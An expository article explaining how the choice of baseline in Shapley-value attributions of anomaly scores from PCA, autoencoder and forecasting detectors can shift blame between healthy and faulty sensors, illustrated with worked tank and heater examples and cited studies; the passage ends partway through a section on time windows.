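# How the choice of baseline changes Shapley explanations of anomaly scores

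## Anomaly scores, Shapley values and baselines

Anomaly detection finds observations that do not fit a system's usual behaviour, such as a stuck valve in a plant or hostile traffic on a network. Many detectors reduce each observation to one number, the *anomaly score*, which is larger for more unusual observations. An operator who receives an alarm mainly needs to know which sensor to inspect, but cannot tell from the score alone. A common way to identify the sensor is to use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among the parties that produced it. Here the total is the score and the parties are the sensor readings. The calculation repeatedly treats some readings as missing and replaces them with substitute values, called the *baseline*. The choice of baseline therefore affects which sensor appears responsible for the anomaly.

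### Scores from a model of normal data

*A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (Takeishi and Kawahara, 2023) describes the usual procedure for this kind of detector, which has two phases. First, a model learns from normal records only, so it needs no examples of faults. Then the detector computes a score e(x) for each new observation x with d inputs and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Takeishi and Kawahara call this setting semi-supervised; other writers call it unsupervised detection or novelty detection.

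An *error-based detector* takes its score from the error of the model. In the most familiar version the model reconstructs its input. An encoder f compresses the observation into a smaller set of numbers, a decoder g expands those numbers again, and the score is the squared distance between the original and the copy:

e(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

The pair f and g may come from principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions along which the training data vary most, or from an autoencoder, a neural network that copies its input through a narrow middle layer. Both methods preserve the patterns in the normal data better than other patterns, so they tend to distort unusual observations.

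Other error-based detectors forecast. A model h predicts the readings at time t from the previous w readings, and the score is the size of the miss:

e(x) = ‖xₜ − h(xₜ₋w, …, xₜ₋₁)‖²

Here the input x includes both past and current readings, so a high score can come from unusual current readings or from unusual recent past readings that made the forecast inaccurate.

Some detectors base the anomaly score on probability density rather than on an error. They estimate the density q of normal data, for instance with a mixture of Gaussian distributions, and use the negative log-likelihood, e(x) = −log q(x), which grows as the observation x becomes less probable.

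### Why the largest error can fall on a healthy sensor

The squared errors above are sums with one term per sensor, but the sensor with the largest term is not necessarily the one responsible for a high score. The model computes every reconstructed reading from all the inputs, so a false reading from one sensor changes the encoder's compressed representation and therefore the reconstructed readings of other sensors that are working correctly.

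Suppose a machine has two sensors, and in normal operation sensor 1 always reads twice as much as sensor 2. A PCA detector with a single component has learned this line. The machine is now idle, so both sensors should read 0, but sensor 1 is stuck at 5. The detector receives (5, 0) and reconstructs it as (4, 2), the nearest point on the line. The squared error is 1 for the stuck sensor and 4 for the healthy one.

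In *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, Takeishi (2019) used a small experiment to measure how often raw reconstruction errors and Shapley values identify an altered feature. He used 11 specifications of cars and trucks from 2004, fitting the PCA on 300 vehicles and testing on 87. In each of 957 trials, he replaced one value of one test vehicle with the highest value of that feature in the test set. In one trial he altered weight, but the largest error fell on engine size. Overall, the largest raw error fell on the altered feature in 31.6% of trials, and the largest Shapley value did so in 48.4%. When he inserted the lowest value instead, the figures were 27.1% and 48.4%.

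That is a clear gain, although the wrong feature still ranked first in more than half of the trials. Some of those misses may be vehicles whose value was already close to the extreme, so the replacement changed little. Raw errors are also informative. On the anomalous records in ten public anomaly-detection data sets, Takeishi found typical correlations of 0.66 to 0.99 between each feature's raw error and its Shapley value, so the two methods often give similar results. Shapley values can also mislead. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, studied pairs of sensors with dependent readings, where only the second sensor was anomalous. In some of these cases, a test based on the Shapley value picked the healthy first sensor with a probability that approached one as the anomaly grew.

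The Shapley value has the practical advantage of not requiring a score that splits into one term per sensor. Takeishi and Kawahara point out that the scores from many nonlinear density models cannot be split this way.

### The Shapley formula

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, introduce the idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. If the profit is known for every possible group of employees, one can ask how much profit rises when a given person joins each group, and average the answers. In an explanation of an anomaly score the employees, or *players*, are the inputs. A *coalition* S is the set of inputs that keep their observed values while the rest are missing, and the *value function* v is the rule that gives a score v(S) to every coalition. The Shapley value of input i is

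φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The right-hand bracket is the change in the score when input i joins the coalition. The left-hand bracket is a weight. Imagine switching the inputs from missing to observed one at a time, in some order. There are d! possible orders, and the weight is the share of them in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is thus the average effect of input i on the score over all orders. The averaging matters because in a reconstruction model the effect of one reading depends on which other readings are already in place.

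Several properties make the result attractive as a way of sharing out blame:

- *Efficiency*: the values of all inputs sum to the score with every input present minus the score with none, which here means the observed score minus the baseline score.
- *Symmetry*: two inputs that make the same difference to every coalition receive the same value.
- *Dummy*: an input that never changes the score of any coalition receives zero.

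The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies both these conditions and linearity, as Merrick and Taly (2019) recall in *The Explanation Game*. Linearity means that the Shapley values of a sum of two value functions are the sums of the separate Shapley values.

Chen and colleagues stress that the guaranteed properties hold for the value function, which is not the same as the model. Merrick and Taly illustrate this with a toy model that recommends job applicants to a removal firm based only on whether they are male. One popular value function fills in missing inputs according to their correlation with the present ones. Under it, "is a good lifter" receives exactly as much credit as "is male", although the model does not use lifting ability. The arithmetic is correct, and the unwelcome result comes from how the value function handles missing inputs.

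### Filling in a missing input

An autoencoder with 78 inputs needs 78 numbers and cannot handle missing values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, note that most models have the same limitation. One could train a separate model for every coalition, but d inputs have 2ᵈ coalitions, and Takeishi and Kawahara dismiss the idea as unrealistic. The usual remedy is to keep the one trained model and replace each missing reading with its baseline, which is often called *occlusion*.

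Merrick and Taly write the outcome as a *composite input* z(x, r, S), which takes its values from the observation x for the inputs in S and from the baseline r for all the others. The value function is the anomaly score of the composite, v(S) = e(z(x, r, S)). The composite is the baseline when the coalition S is empty and the observation when S contains every input.

We return to the stuck sensor example, using (2, 1), a normal record of the machine under light load, as the baseline. This detector's score is e(x) = (x₁ − 2x₂)² / 5, and we need to evaluate four coalitions.

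| Inputs at observed values | Composite input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 1) | 0 |
| sensor 1 | (5, 1) | 1.8 |
| sensor 2 | (2, 0) | 0.8 |
| both | (5, 0) | 5 |

Sensor 1 raises the score by 1.8 if it switches first and by 4.2 if it switches second, an average of 3. Sensor 2 raises it by 0.8 or 3.2, an average of 2. The two values sum to 5, as efficiency requires. The stuck sensor now has the larger value, although it did not have the larger raw error. If sensor 2 had read exactly its baseline value, switching it would not have changed the score, and its Shapley value would have been zero by the dummy property.

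A single record is a narrow basis for comparison, so many explanations use a *background set*, a collection of records that each serve as a baseline. The value function then averages the scores of the resulting composites. Merrick and Taly show that, because Shapley values are linear, this gives the same answer as computing the Shapley values against each record separately and averaging them. The average can hide large contributions. In Merrick and Taly's example of a model that predicts bicycle hire, the hour of the day had a tiny average value because its positive and negative contributions cancelled, yet it had the largest absolute value of any input against more than 60% of the individual background records.

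Another family of value functions draws the missing readings from their probability distribution given the readings in the coalition. Takeishi's experiment with the cars belongs to this family, since probabilistic PCA gives that distribution exactly. For most detectors, the distribution is hard to compute. Takeishi and Kawahara also object that a distribution learned from normal data is no longer reliable when the readings in the coalition are abnormal.

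### Estimating the values, and choosing the players

With two sensors the whole table fits on a page. With 78 inputs there are about 3 × 10²³ coalitions, and some form of sampling is unavoidable. The most widely used is KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced. It represents each sampled coalition as a row of ones and zeros, one for every input that keeps its observed value, and computes the coalition's score from the composite inputs. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the score from the ones and zeros. Each coalition enters the regression with the weight

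(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. This favours coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full, in which the effect of a single input is easiest to see. If the regression covered every coalition, its coefficients would be exactly the Shapley values; with a sample they are estimates, and two runs can differ somewhat. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition. In practice that means the method fixes the intercept at the baseline score and forces the coefficients to sum to the rest, so efficiency holds even for the estimates. By default the SHAP software library, which implements the method, re-evaluates the model 2,048 times plus twice the number of inputs for each explanation, or 2,204 times for 78 inputs.

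Sensor data increase the number of coalitions further, because a detector often reads a whole window of time. Twenty sensors over ten time steps give 200 readings, and so 200 players if each reading is a player. If each sensor's whole trace is one player instead, there are 20 players and about a million coalitions, and the operator gets one value per sensor. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) forms such groups before the calculation, either by time step, by sensor or actuator, or by industrial process, and applies them to attacks on a water-treatment system. It is more common to compute a value for every reading and then add up each sensor's values. The two methods can give different results when three or more readings act jointly on the score.

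*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) divides the window by both sensor and time. It groups sensors whose readings depend on each other, cuts each group's history where its statistical distribution shifts, and treats one group over one stretch of time as a player. This can show that a pressure and a flow were abnormal together in a particular interval, which a single value per sensor cannot show. However the players are grouped, removing one means replacing all its readings, so when a player is a sensor's trace, the baseline must also be a trace, though it can be flat.

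### From a baseline score to an alarm

Roshan and Zafar (2021), in *Utilizing XAI Technique to Improve Autoencoder Based Model*, trained an autoencoder on benign network traffic with 78 features per record. They used the mean squared reconstruction error as the anomaly score and gave KernelSHAP a background set of 200 benign records. The SHAP library reports the average score of the background set as the base value, which here was 0.025. One attack record scored 0.73, so its Shapley values sum to roughly 0.71, with some features raising the score and others lowering it. A normal record scored 0.01, so its values sum to about −0.015 and explain why it was slightly easier to reconstruct than the average background record.

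Roshan and Zafar describe the base value as the output when all features are null. That wording could mislead, because missing features take their values from benign records rather than being left blank or set to zero. The Shapley values account only for the difference between the observed score and 0.025, the autoencoder's error on ordinary traffic.

Merrick and Taly compare choosing a baseline to explaining why an essay received a B+. The useful comparison is with essays that received an A−, rather than with every essay in the pile. Similarly, explaining an anomaly score always means comparing the observation with a baseline, and the explanation can depend on which baseline is used. For the stuck sensor, a baseline of (4, 2), which is as normal as (2, 1), would assign 4 of the 5 units to the healthy sensor.

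## How the baseline changes the attributions of an error score

An *attribution* is the share of the anomaly score that an explanation assigns to one input. For the stuck sensor, moving the baseline from (2, 1) to (4, 2) shifted most of the score onto the healthy sensor, although both baselines were normal. A simpler case shows how this shift happens and how large it can be.

### Two sensors that should agree

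Take an invented plant in which two level sensors sit on the same tank and normally agree. A PCA detector with one component has learned the line x₁ = x₂. It reconstructs both readings as their average, so its squared error is

e(x) = (x₁ − x₂)² / 2

The tank's level is now 9 metres. Sensor 1 correctly reads 9, but sensor 2 wrongly reads 7. The detector reconstructs (9, 7) as (8, 8), which gives each sensor a raw error of 1 and the observation a score of 2.

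Any record with equal readings is a normal baseline, so call the baseline (m, m). The four coalitions then have these scores:

| Inputs at observed values | Composite input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | (m, m) | 0 |
| sensor 1 | (9, m) | (9 − m)² / 2 |
| sensor 2 | (m, 7) | (m − 7)² / 2 |
| both | (9, 7) | 2 |

Each Shapley value averages the effect of switching a sensor first and the effect of switching it second:

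φ₁ = ½ [(9 − m)²/2 − 0] + ½ [2 − (m − 7)²/2] = 9 − m

φ₂ = ½ [(m − 7)²/2 − 0] + ½ [2 − (9 − m)²/2] = m − 7

| Baseline | Sensor 1 (healthy) | Sensor 2 (faulty) | Larger attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 4 | −2 | healthy sensor |
| (7, 7) | 2 | 0 | healthy sensor |
| (8, 8) | 1 | 1 | tie |
| (9, 9) | 0 | 2 | faulty sensor |

An engineer might check whether the baseline is a normal record and whether the attributions add up to the score. All four rows pass both checks, because each baseline has a score of zero and each pair of attributions sums to 2. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls the second check completeness and notes that it is trivial for any method that satisfies it by construction, as Shapley values do.

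More elaborate checks can also miss the problem. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) describes a fast way to estimate Shapley values for neural networks that map one physical field to another. In two of its test problems, replacing missing values with zero or with the sample's own mean made no meaningful difference to measured faithfulness. For one sample of flow through porous ground, however, the two baselines produced very different attributions. That test used separate reference values for each baseline, so a good result shows that the estimates suit the chosen baseline but is little evidence that the baseline was a good choice.

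For any pair of readings from the tank, the sensor farther from the baseline receives the larger attribution, because φ₁ − φ₂ equals half the difference between the sensors' squared distances from m. The detector measures only how much the sensors disagree, not the true level, so the baseline in effect serves as a guess at that level. The same readings would get the same score if the tank stood at 7 metres and sensor 1 read 2 metres too high. In that case, the baseline (7, 7) would correctly give sensor 1 the larger attribution.

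If the guess is exactly right, every healthy sensor reads its baseline value and so receives zero attribution. This holds for any error-based detector with any number of sensors. If the guess is too low, the faulty sensor ranks first only if the guess is off by less than half the size of the fault. Here the fault is 2 metres, so m must be above 8 for sensor 2 to rank first. If sensor 2 read 8.8 instead of 7, m would have to be above 8.9. Smaller faults therefore need a more accurate baseline.

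The same reasoning extends to PCA detectors with more sensors. Takeishi writes the PCA reconstruction error as a quadratic function of the input. In such a function the inputs interact only in pairs, and the Shapley value divides each pair's joint effect equally. If the model reconstructs the baseline r without error, the result is

φᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)

where x̂ᵢ is the reconstructed reading. The attribution is the sensor's distance from its baseline multiplied by its raw error, with both signs kept. In the tank the raw errors have equal size, so the distances alone decide the ranking. For the stuck sensor with the baseline (2, 1), the distances are 3 and −1 and the errors are 1 and −2, which gives the attributions 3 and 2 found earlier.

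### What a negative attribution means

With the baseline at 5, the faulty sensor, sensor 2, receives −2, the average of its effects on the score in the two switching orders. If it switches first, from 5 to 7, the score rises from 0 to 2, because the readings in the composite (5, 7) are no longer equal. If it switches second, sensor 1 already reads 9, so moving sensor 2 from 5 to 7 narrows the gap and the score falls from 8 to 2, a change of −6.

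A negative attribution means that the observed reading lowers the score, on average, compared with the baseline reading, but the sensor may still be faulty. In the PCA formula, the attribution is negative whenever the reading lies between its baseline and its reconstruction, as 7 lies between 5 and 8. The broken sensor has a negative attribution here, so an operator who ruled out every sensor with a negative value would wrongly rule it out.

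A value of zero is also ambiguous. The reading may equal its baseline, or it may differ from the baseline and happen to match its reconstruction.

The sign of an attribution can even depend on a small difference in how one treats a missing input. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) considers a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with an observation of (5, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), and reports attributions of 2.5 and −1.5. Those numbers follow if the function skips a missing input, so that input 1 alone yields 5. If zero replaces the missing input, as the paper's own definition requires, either input alone yields 0, and both attributions are 0.5.

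### When the average record is itself abnormal

The baselines for the tank were all normal, but an average of normal records can be abnormal. Suppose an electric heater has a resistance of one ohm, so its current x₁ in amperes and its power x₂ in watts satisfy x₂ = x₁². The heater is off half the time and draws 10 amperes the other half. Its normal records are (0, 0) and (10, 100), and their mean is (5, 50). At 5 amperes the heater would give off 25 watts, not 50, so it can never be in the average state.

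Suppose also that the detector's model has learned the law, and that the score is e(x) = (x₂ − x₁²)². The mean then has a score of 625. The table compares two faults that occur while the heater is on. Each pair of attributions lists the current sensor first and the power meter second.

| Fault | Observation | Score | Attributions, baseline (5, 50) | Attributions, baseline (10, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
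| power meter reads low | (10, 90) | 100 | −1125, 600 | 0, 100 |
| current sensor reads low | (8, 100) | 1296 | −2379, 3050 | 1296, 0 |

With the mean baseline, the attributions for the first fault sum to 100 − 625 = −525, by the efficiency property. An operator who wants to know why the score is high instead learns why it is lower than the score of an impossible state. The mean baseline also ranks the power meter first in both rows, whichever instrument is at fault. The baseline (10, 100), which matches the heater's actual state, attributes the whole score to the faulty instrument in both rows.

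This problem arises only with a nonlinear model. PCA measures departures from the mean and reconstructs the mean perfectly, so the mean always has a score of zero. The heater's two normal records lie on a straight line, and a linear model fitted to them alone would give (5, 50) a low score. An autoencoder may not reconstruct the mean perfectly, so the mean can have a score above zero.

Passing a baseline through the detector before using it shows whether the baseline is abnormal. The test uses the score of the average record, which differs from the average score of the records. Roshan and Zafar's base value is an average score, so it stays low as long as each benign record scores low. For the heater, the normal records have an average score of 0, but their average record scores 625.

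Data from natural systems can have the same shape. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) study the Lorenz-63 system, three equations derived from a simplified model of fluid convection. Over time, the system's states trace a butterfly shape with two lobes, and their average lies between the lobes. They trained a neural network to forecast the system a short time ahead, and it explained 99.99% of the variance in held-out data. They compared the network's attributions with reference values computed from the equations. The two could differ most where the network forecast best, so a model's accuracy does not guarantee that its attributions are physically meaningful.

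### Replacing the input, the target or both

A reconstruction error compares the model's output with the model's own input. Replacing a reading with its baseline therefore changes two things at once, the information that goes into the model and the *target*, the value that the output has to match. For a composite input z, the value function is

v(S) = ‖z − g(f(z))‖²

and z appears on both sides of the minus sign.

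A forecast error allows another choice. The model predicts the current readings xₜ from a window of past readings, and one can replace readings in the window while keeping the observed target:

v(S) = ‖xₜ − h(z)‖²

Here z contains only past readings, so the current readings are not players and cannot receive any attribution, even if one of them is false. The baseline score is now the error between a forecast made from baseline readings and what the sensors reported. It can therefore be large even if the baseline is a normal record.

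Suppose a model of the tank forecasts each sensor's next reading as the average of the two sensors' last readings, (9, 7). The tank's level stays at 9 metres, and the baseline for the past readings is the true state, (9, 9).

| Score being explained | Sensor 1 (healthy) | Sensor 2 (faulty) |
|---|---|---|
| reconstruction error of (9, 7) | 0 | 2 |
| squared forecast error for sensor 1, which next reads 9 | 0 | 1 |
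| squared forecast error for sensor 2, which next reads 7 | 0 | −3 |

The faulty sensor's attribution changes sign between rows, even though the fault and the baseline stay the same. In the last row, the baseline readings produce a forecast of 9 metres, 2 metres above the false target of 7, so the squared error is 4. Inserting the false past reading moves the forecast to 8 and cuts the squared error to 1, because that reading is consistent with the false target.

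Dahm and colleagues (2025), in *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, found this pattern in data from PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University. Their neural network forecast the neutron count five seconds ahead from recent readings of eight signals. They then altered records of the reactor running at steady power to show a shutdown. The false neutron count was the target. Other falsified signals, taken from the same recorded shutdown, received negative attributions, while genuine signals received attributions near zero. For example, the attribution for the neutron count's rate of change was near zero in records where that signal was genuine and negative where it was false.

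A search for the largest positive value would have missed those falsified signals. Dahm and colleagues instead looked for signals whose changes reduced the error, and interpreted this as a sign that they came from the same source as the target. That works if one already suspects the target, but an input can also reduce the error of a genuine target simply because it helps forecast it.

Vasili and colleagues (2025) explained a reconstruction error in a related study of the same reactor, *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*. An autoencoder reconstructed ten-second windows of nine signals during an emergency shutdown, while simulated intruders replayed old recordings of steady operation. The baseline was the expected course of each signal during a shutdown, and it replaced readings in both the input and the target. The falsified signals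 received positive attributions. For the three signals that track reactor power, their attributions started at zero and rose for about 15 seconds, the time the real signals would have taken to fall. Vasili and colleagues state that the choice of baseline strongly affects what the attributions mean. The two reactor studies also show that the choice of target matters, because false signals received attributions of opposite sign in the two studies.

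One remedy for forecast errors is to make the target a player too. In the last row of the tank's table, if the baseline for sensor 2's next reading is also 9, sensor 2's false past reading receives −1 and its false next reading receives 2. Sensor 2's total attribution is then 1, which is the whole forecast error, and sensor 1's is still zero.

In *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, Antwarg and colleagues (2019) compute Shapley values for reconstructed feature values, not for the error. They do this for the features with the largest reconstruction errors, then relate the Shapley values to each feature's observed value. The observed value is a fixed point of comparison, much like the target of a forecast.

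The baseline still affects the attributions under this approach. The detector reconstructs sensor 1 as 8, but the sensor reads 9. With a baseline of (9, 9), the attributions for the reconstructed value are 0 and −1, so sensor 2 moves the reconstruction away from the true reading. With a baseline of (5, 5), they are 2 and 1, so both sensors appear to move the reconstruction towards 9.

### What the axioms settle

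Sundararajan and Najmi call the method used for the tank, in which one fixed record replaces every missing input, *Baseline Shapley*. They point out that many methods are justified by the Shapley value's uniqueness but still disagree, because each turns a model into a value function in its own way. They therefore state the desired properties for the model itself. Under minor technical conditions, they prove that Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy and symmetry in this form, together with affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity. *Affine scale invariance* means that changing an input's units, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change its attribution. *Demand monotonicity* means that if the model's output never falls as an input rises, raising that input cannot reduce its attribution.

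The theorem takes the baseline as given, so it provides no reason to prefer 9 to 5. All four explanations of the tank, including the two that put the healthy sensor first, satisfy all of these properties. Symmetry does not require the sensors to tie, because it covers only inputs with equal observed values and equal baseline values. The theorem does rule out some errors. For example, Baseline Shapley would give lifting ability no attribution in Merrick and Taly's hiring model that uses only sex.

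Scale invariance holds only if the baseline changes units along with the data. Many implementations use zero as the default baseline, and what zero means depends on how the engineer prepared the data. Higgs and colleagues subtracted each variable's mean before training, so a zero baseline would be the mean. Dahm and colleagues scaled each signal to run from zero to one over the training data, so a zero baseline would be the lowest reading in those data.

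The composite inputs may also cause trouble. With the baseline at 5, one composite is (9, 5), which scores 8, four times the score of the actual observation. Sarpong and Commey warn that a model's output on inputs far from its training data is extrapolation. Sundararajan and Najmi compare Baseline Shapley with Integrated Gradients, which moves all inputs together in a straight line from baseline to observation and adds up the model's sensitivity along the way. Integrated Gradients avoids abrupt mixtures of baseline and observed values, and its attributions can differ from those of Baseline Shapley. For the cube of the sum of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an observation of (5, 1), Baseline Shapley assigns 170 and 46 to the two inputs, while Integrated Gradients assigns 180 and 36.

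For the tank, however, Integrated Gradients gives exactly 9 − m and m − 7, the same as the Shapley values. The two methods agree for every quadratic score, including every PCA reconstruction error. The healthy sensor therefore ranks first under both methods when m is 5, and the cause is the baseline rather than strange composites.

Avoiding a baseline does not guarantee the right answer either. Blum and colleagues used a value function based on the probability density of the readings in each coalition, which requires no substitute values. The method failed when the normal readings of two sensors had a correlation of 0.8 and only sensor 2 was anomalous. One of the two equally weighted terms in sensor 1's Shapley value measures how improbable its reading is given sensor 2's. As sensor 2's reading moves further from normal, a normal reading from sensor 1 becomes less probable by this measure,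 so the method attributes more of the anomaly to sensor 1.

Fang and Blum (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, analysed the case where sensor 1 is under attack, with a value function that compares the density of attacked and normal readings. They compared how well the Shapley value identifies the attack with a simpler test that uses only sensor 1's readings. For two strongly correlated Gaussian sensors and a constant false offset, they proved that the Shapley value makes fewer errors than the simpler test if the correlation is positive and more if it is negative. If the sensors are independent, the two tests are identical. These results assume that the densities are known exactly, which is rarely the case for a plant operator.

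### Explanations as contrasts

Merrick and Taly treat every attribution as the answer to a question of the form "why this output rather than that one?" and ask users to state the question before computing anything. In one example, a model of loan defaults gave a rejected applicant a risk score of 0.28. Compared with all applications, whose average score was 0.14, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00, so all three would have looked irrelevant. Compared with accepted applications only, which averaged 0.05, they received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. This second comparison is closer to what a rejected applicant wants to know.

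Sundararajan and Najmi similarly choose the baseline to suit the explanation's reader. They suggest setting the baseline age to the applicant's own, because an applicant cannot change their age. Age then receives zero, and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. If a technician has just checked an instrument by hand, an engineer could likewise set its baseline to its current reading. This excludes the instrument from the possible causes, provided the check was right.

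On this view, all four explanations of the tank are correct, but they answer different questions. With the baseline at 5, the attributions explain why the score is higher than it would be if the tank stood at 5 metres and both sensors worked. Sensor 1 receives a larger attribution because its reading is further from 5 than sensor 2's. With the baseline at 9, they explain why the score is higher than it would be if both sensors worked and the tank stood at its present level. An operator deciding which sensor to replace needs the second explanation.

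Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which a zero baseline and a mean baseline could lead Integrated Gradients to give most features opposite signs for the same input. Following the contrastive view, they consider this dependence on the baseline correct unless a researcher hides the choice or presents the result as the only possible one.

That standard suits a loan decision, where several comparisons may be equally legitimate, but it is too weak for finding faults, where the explanation has to identify which of the two sensors is broken. An engineer who reports a baseline of (5, 5) meets the standard but still sends the technician to the wrong sensor. To choose (9, 9) instead, the engineer needs outside evidence about the tank's current level, such as readings from just before the fault or records from similar conditions.

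## Global averages and random background sets under changing conditions

Determining the tank's current state takes extra work, and most explanation software doesn't require it. The baseline usually comes from the training data as a whole. This is reasonable for a system that always runs in much the same way, but many plants do not. An *operating regime* is a state in which a system normally runs, such as full power, start-up or shutdown, and a *transient* is a period in which the system moves from one regime to another. A baseline that pools data from all the regimes may not match any of them.

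### Common defaults

A constant baseline takes the least computation. Captum, a widely used explanation library, fills missing inputs with zeros by default, according to *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025).

Another common choice is the *global-mean baseline*, which uses each input's average over all training data regardless of the current regime. It has two versions for time windows. Kim and Park compute one average per variable and hold it constant through the missing stretch. Papadeas and colleagues average the training series position by position, so the baseline is a series that can vary over time. This second version keeps a meaningful shape only if the training series all start at the same point of some cycle, as recordings of a hand gesture do. Windows cut from a continuously running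 plant start at arbitrary moments, so every position has nearly the same average and the baseline is almost flat.

Many analysts prefer a background set of real training records. *MoFed-Guard*, which describes a misbehaviour detector for vehicle networks, uses 200 training windows. *Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma* uses 1,000 randomly sampled training patients. Such sets take a lot of computation because each coalition requires one composite input per background record. For the 78 network features in Roshan and Zafar's study, 2,204 coalitions and 200 records produce about 440,000 composites for a single explanation.

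The SHAP library offers k-means centres as a compromise. The k-means algorithm sorts the training records into k groups of similar records. The centre of each group serves as a baseline, weighted by the number of records in the group. Using ten centres instead of 200 records reduces the number of composites by a factor of 20.

*Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, an early use of a background set with an autoencoder, runs KernelSHAP on individual reconstructed values rather than on the total error. Antwarg and colleagues also tried explaining the total error, by adding a layer to the trained network that computes each feature's error and sums the errors. In most cases, the features with the highest Shapley values in this test also had the highest raw errors. They took this as a sign that SHAP was working, but kept the feature-by-feature method because it gave experts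 more detail.

Papadeas and colleagues compared the zero and average baselines on five time-series datasets and four classifiers. The data included hand gestures, eye movements, a weightlifting exercise and the brightness of stars. For most combinations of dataset and classifier, the choice of baseline made little difference to the measured quality of the explanations. In preliminary tests, a set of random training records did slightly better than either baseline but required much more computation.

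Where the two baselines did differ, which one scored better often depended on the quality measure. One measure replaces the most important points with values from the average member of another class. On this measure, the average baseline scored better for the MiniRocket classifier on the GunPoint gesture data. A second measure replaces the important points with random or average values, and the zero baseline scored better on it for the same classifier and data. On the weightlifting data, the baseline that scored better on the second measure depended on the kind of replacement value. The replacement values are themselves a baseline, so these measures cannot settle the choice of baseline independently. The models also classify whole recordings of one kind of event, and a plant whose operating regime changes is a harder case.

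### Averages that match no regime

The electric heater in the previous section was either off or drawing 10 amperes, so its average state was physically impossible. Equipment that switches between discrete states always has this problem. Franco de la Peña and colleagues used water-treatment data in which 19 of the 44 active sensors and actuators report categories, such as the state of a valve or pump. They encoded these categories as 44 binary columns, one for each state. If a valve is open in 70% of the training records, its global-mean baseline is 0.7 open and 0.3 closed, an input that never occurs in the training data.

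Franco de la Peña and colleagues warn that mean and zero baselines can introduce bias when they do not reflect the data, and they use real records instead. Real records have real valve states, and so do k-means centres if there are enough of them. Two centres fitted to the heater's records would be its two states, (0, 0) and (10, 100), while a single centre would be the mean, which is an impossible state. Setting k below the number of regimes averages some of them together.

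### Composites that mix regimes

Each background record is a possible state, but combining it with the observation may produce an impossible one. In the heater example, suppose the background set contains the two normal states in equal numbers. The detector's score is still the squared difference between the power reading and the square of the current reading. Each pair in the table lists the current sensor's attribution first and the power meter's second.

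| Fault | Observation | Against (0, 0) | Against (10, 100) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| power meter reads low | (10, 90) | 1000, −900 | 0, 100 | 500, −400 |
| current sensor reads low | (8, 100) | −2304, 3600 | 1296, 0 | −504, 1800 |

With the background set, the healthy instrument ranks first for both faults, whereas the mean baseline was right for one of the two. The background set still looks like an improvement by the usual checks, because both of its records score zero and the attributions sum to the observed scores of 100 and 1296.

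The problem comes from composites such as (10, 0), which represents a heater that draws full current and gives off no heat. That composite scores 10,000, a hundred times the score of the real fault, so the mismatch between regimes can outweigh the fault even when most background records come from the right regime. For the power meter's fault, the ranking is correct only if fewer than 5% of the background records come from the off state. For the current sensor's fault, the limit is 18%.

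Slow change can have the same effect as switching. Kim and Park explain a model that predicts the next day's return of the S&P 500, a US stock index, from records for 2005 to 2024. The index rose several-fold in that time, so an average price from the training data is far below the prices of 2022. Their method, which groups variables automatically, put the day's highest price in one group and the opening, lowest and closing prices in another. When averages replace the first group on a day in 2022, the composite has a daily high well below its daily low.

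Their two case studies are 29 April 2022, when the index fell by 3.63%, and a quiet day from the test period. The 10-day and 20-day moving averages of the price received the largest attribution on both days, −0.009 on the day of the fall and −0.008 on the quiet day. Kim and Park interpret the first value as a negative cue from recent trends. But the value was nearly the same on the quiet day, so the attribution may mostly reflect how far recent prices lie above the long-run average.

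### Jumps inside a window

When a detector reads a window of time, the values that fill a missing stretch must also join the observed readings on either side. *WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, 2023) explains clinical time-series models by dividing each variable's history into time windows and treating each window as a player. The simplest version uses windows of equal length. A second version slides one window along the series and compares its inside with its outside, and a third keeps splitting any window whose Shapley value exceeds a threshold.

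Nayebi and colleagues define a coalition's value as the model's expected output given the readings in the observed windows. Taken literally, this means the missing readings depend on their neighbours. After readings of 8.0 and 8.2, a next reading near 8.4 is far more probable than one of 5. A global mean and a randomly drawn record both ignore the neighbours, so the series jumps wherever an observed window meets a filled one. Kim and Park, for example, used mean replacement when they compared WindowSHAP with other methods.

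Merging every ten adjacent hours of a 120-hour record into one window reduces the number of places where a jump can occur in each variable's history from 119 to 11, but it does not make the remaining jumps smaller. Nayebi and colleagues report that this merging cut computing time by 80% compared with KernelSHAP.

#### A healthy ramp

Suppose a sensor reads 8.0, 8.2, 8.4 and 8.6 during a normal start-up. A simple forecaster predicts the next reading by adding the difference between the last two readings to the last one, which gives 8.8. The next reading is 8.8, so the error is zero.

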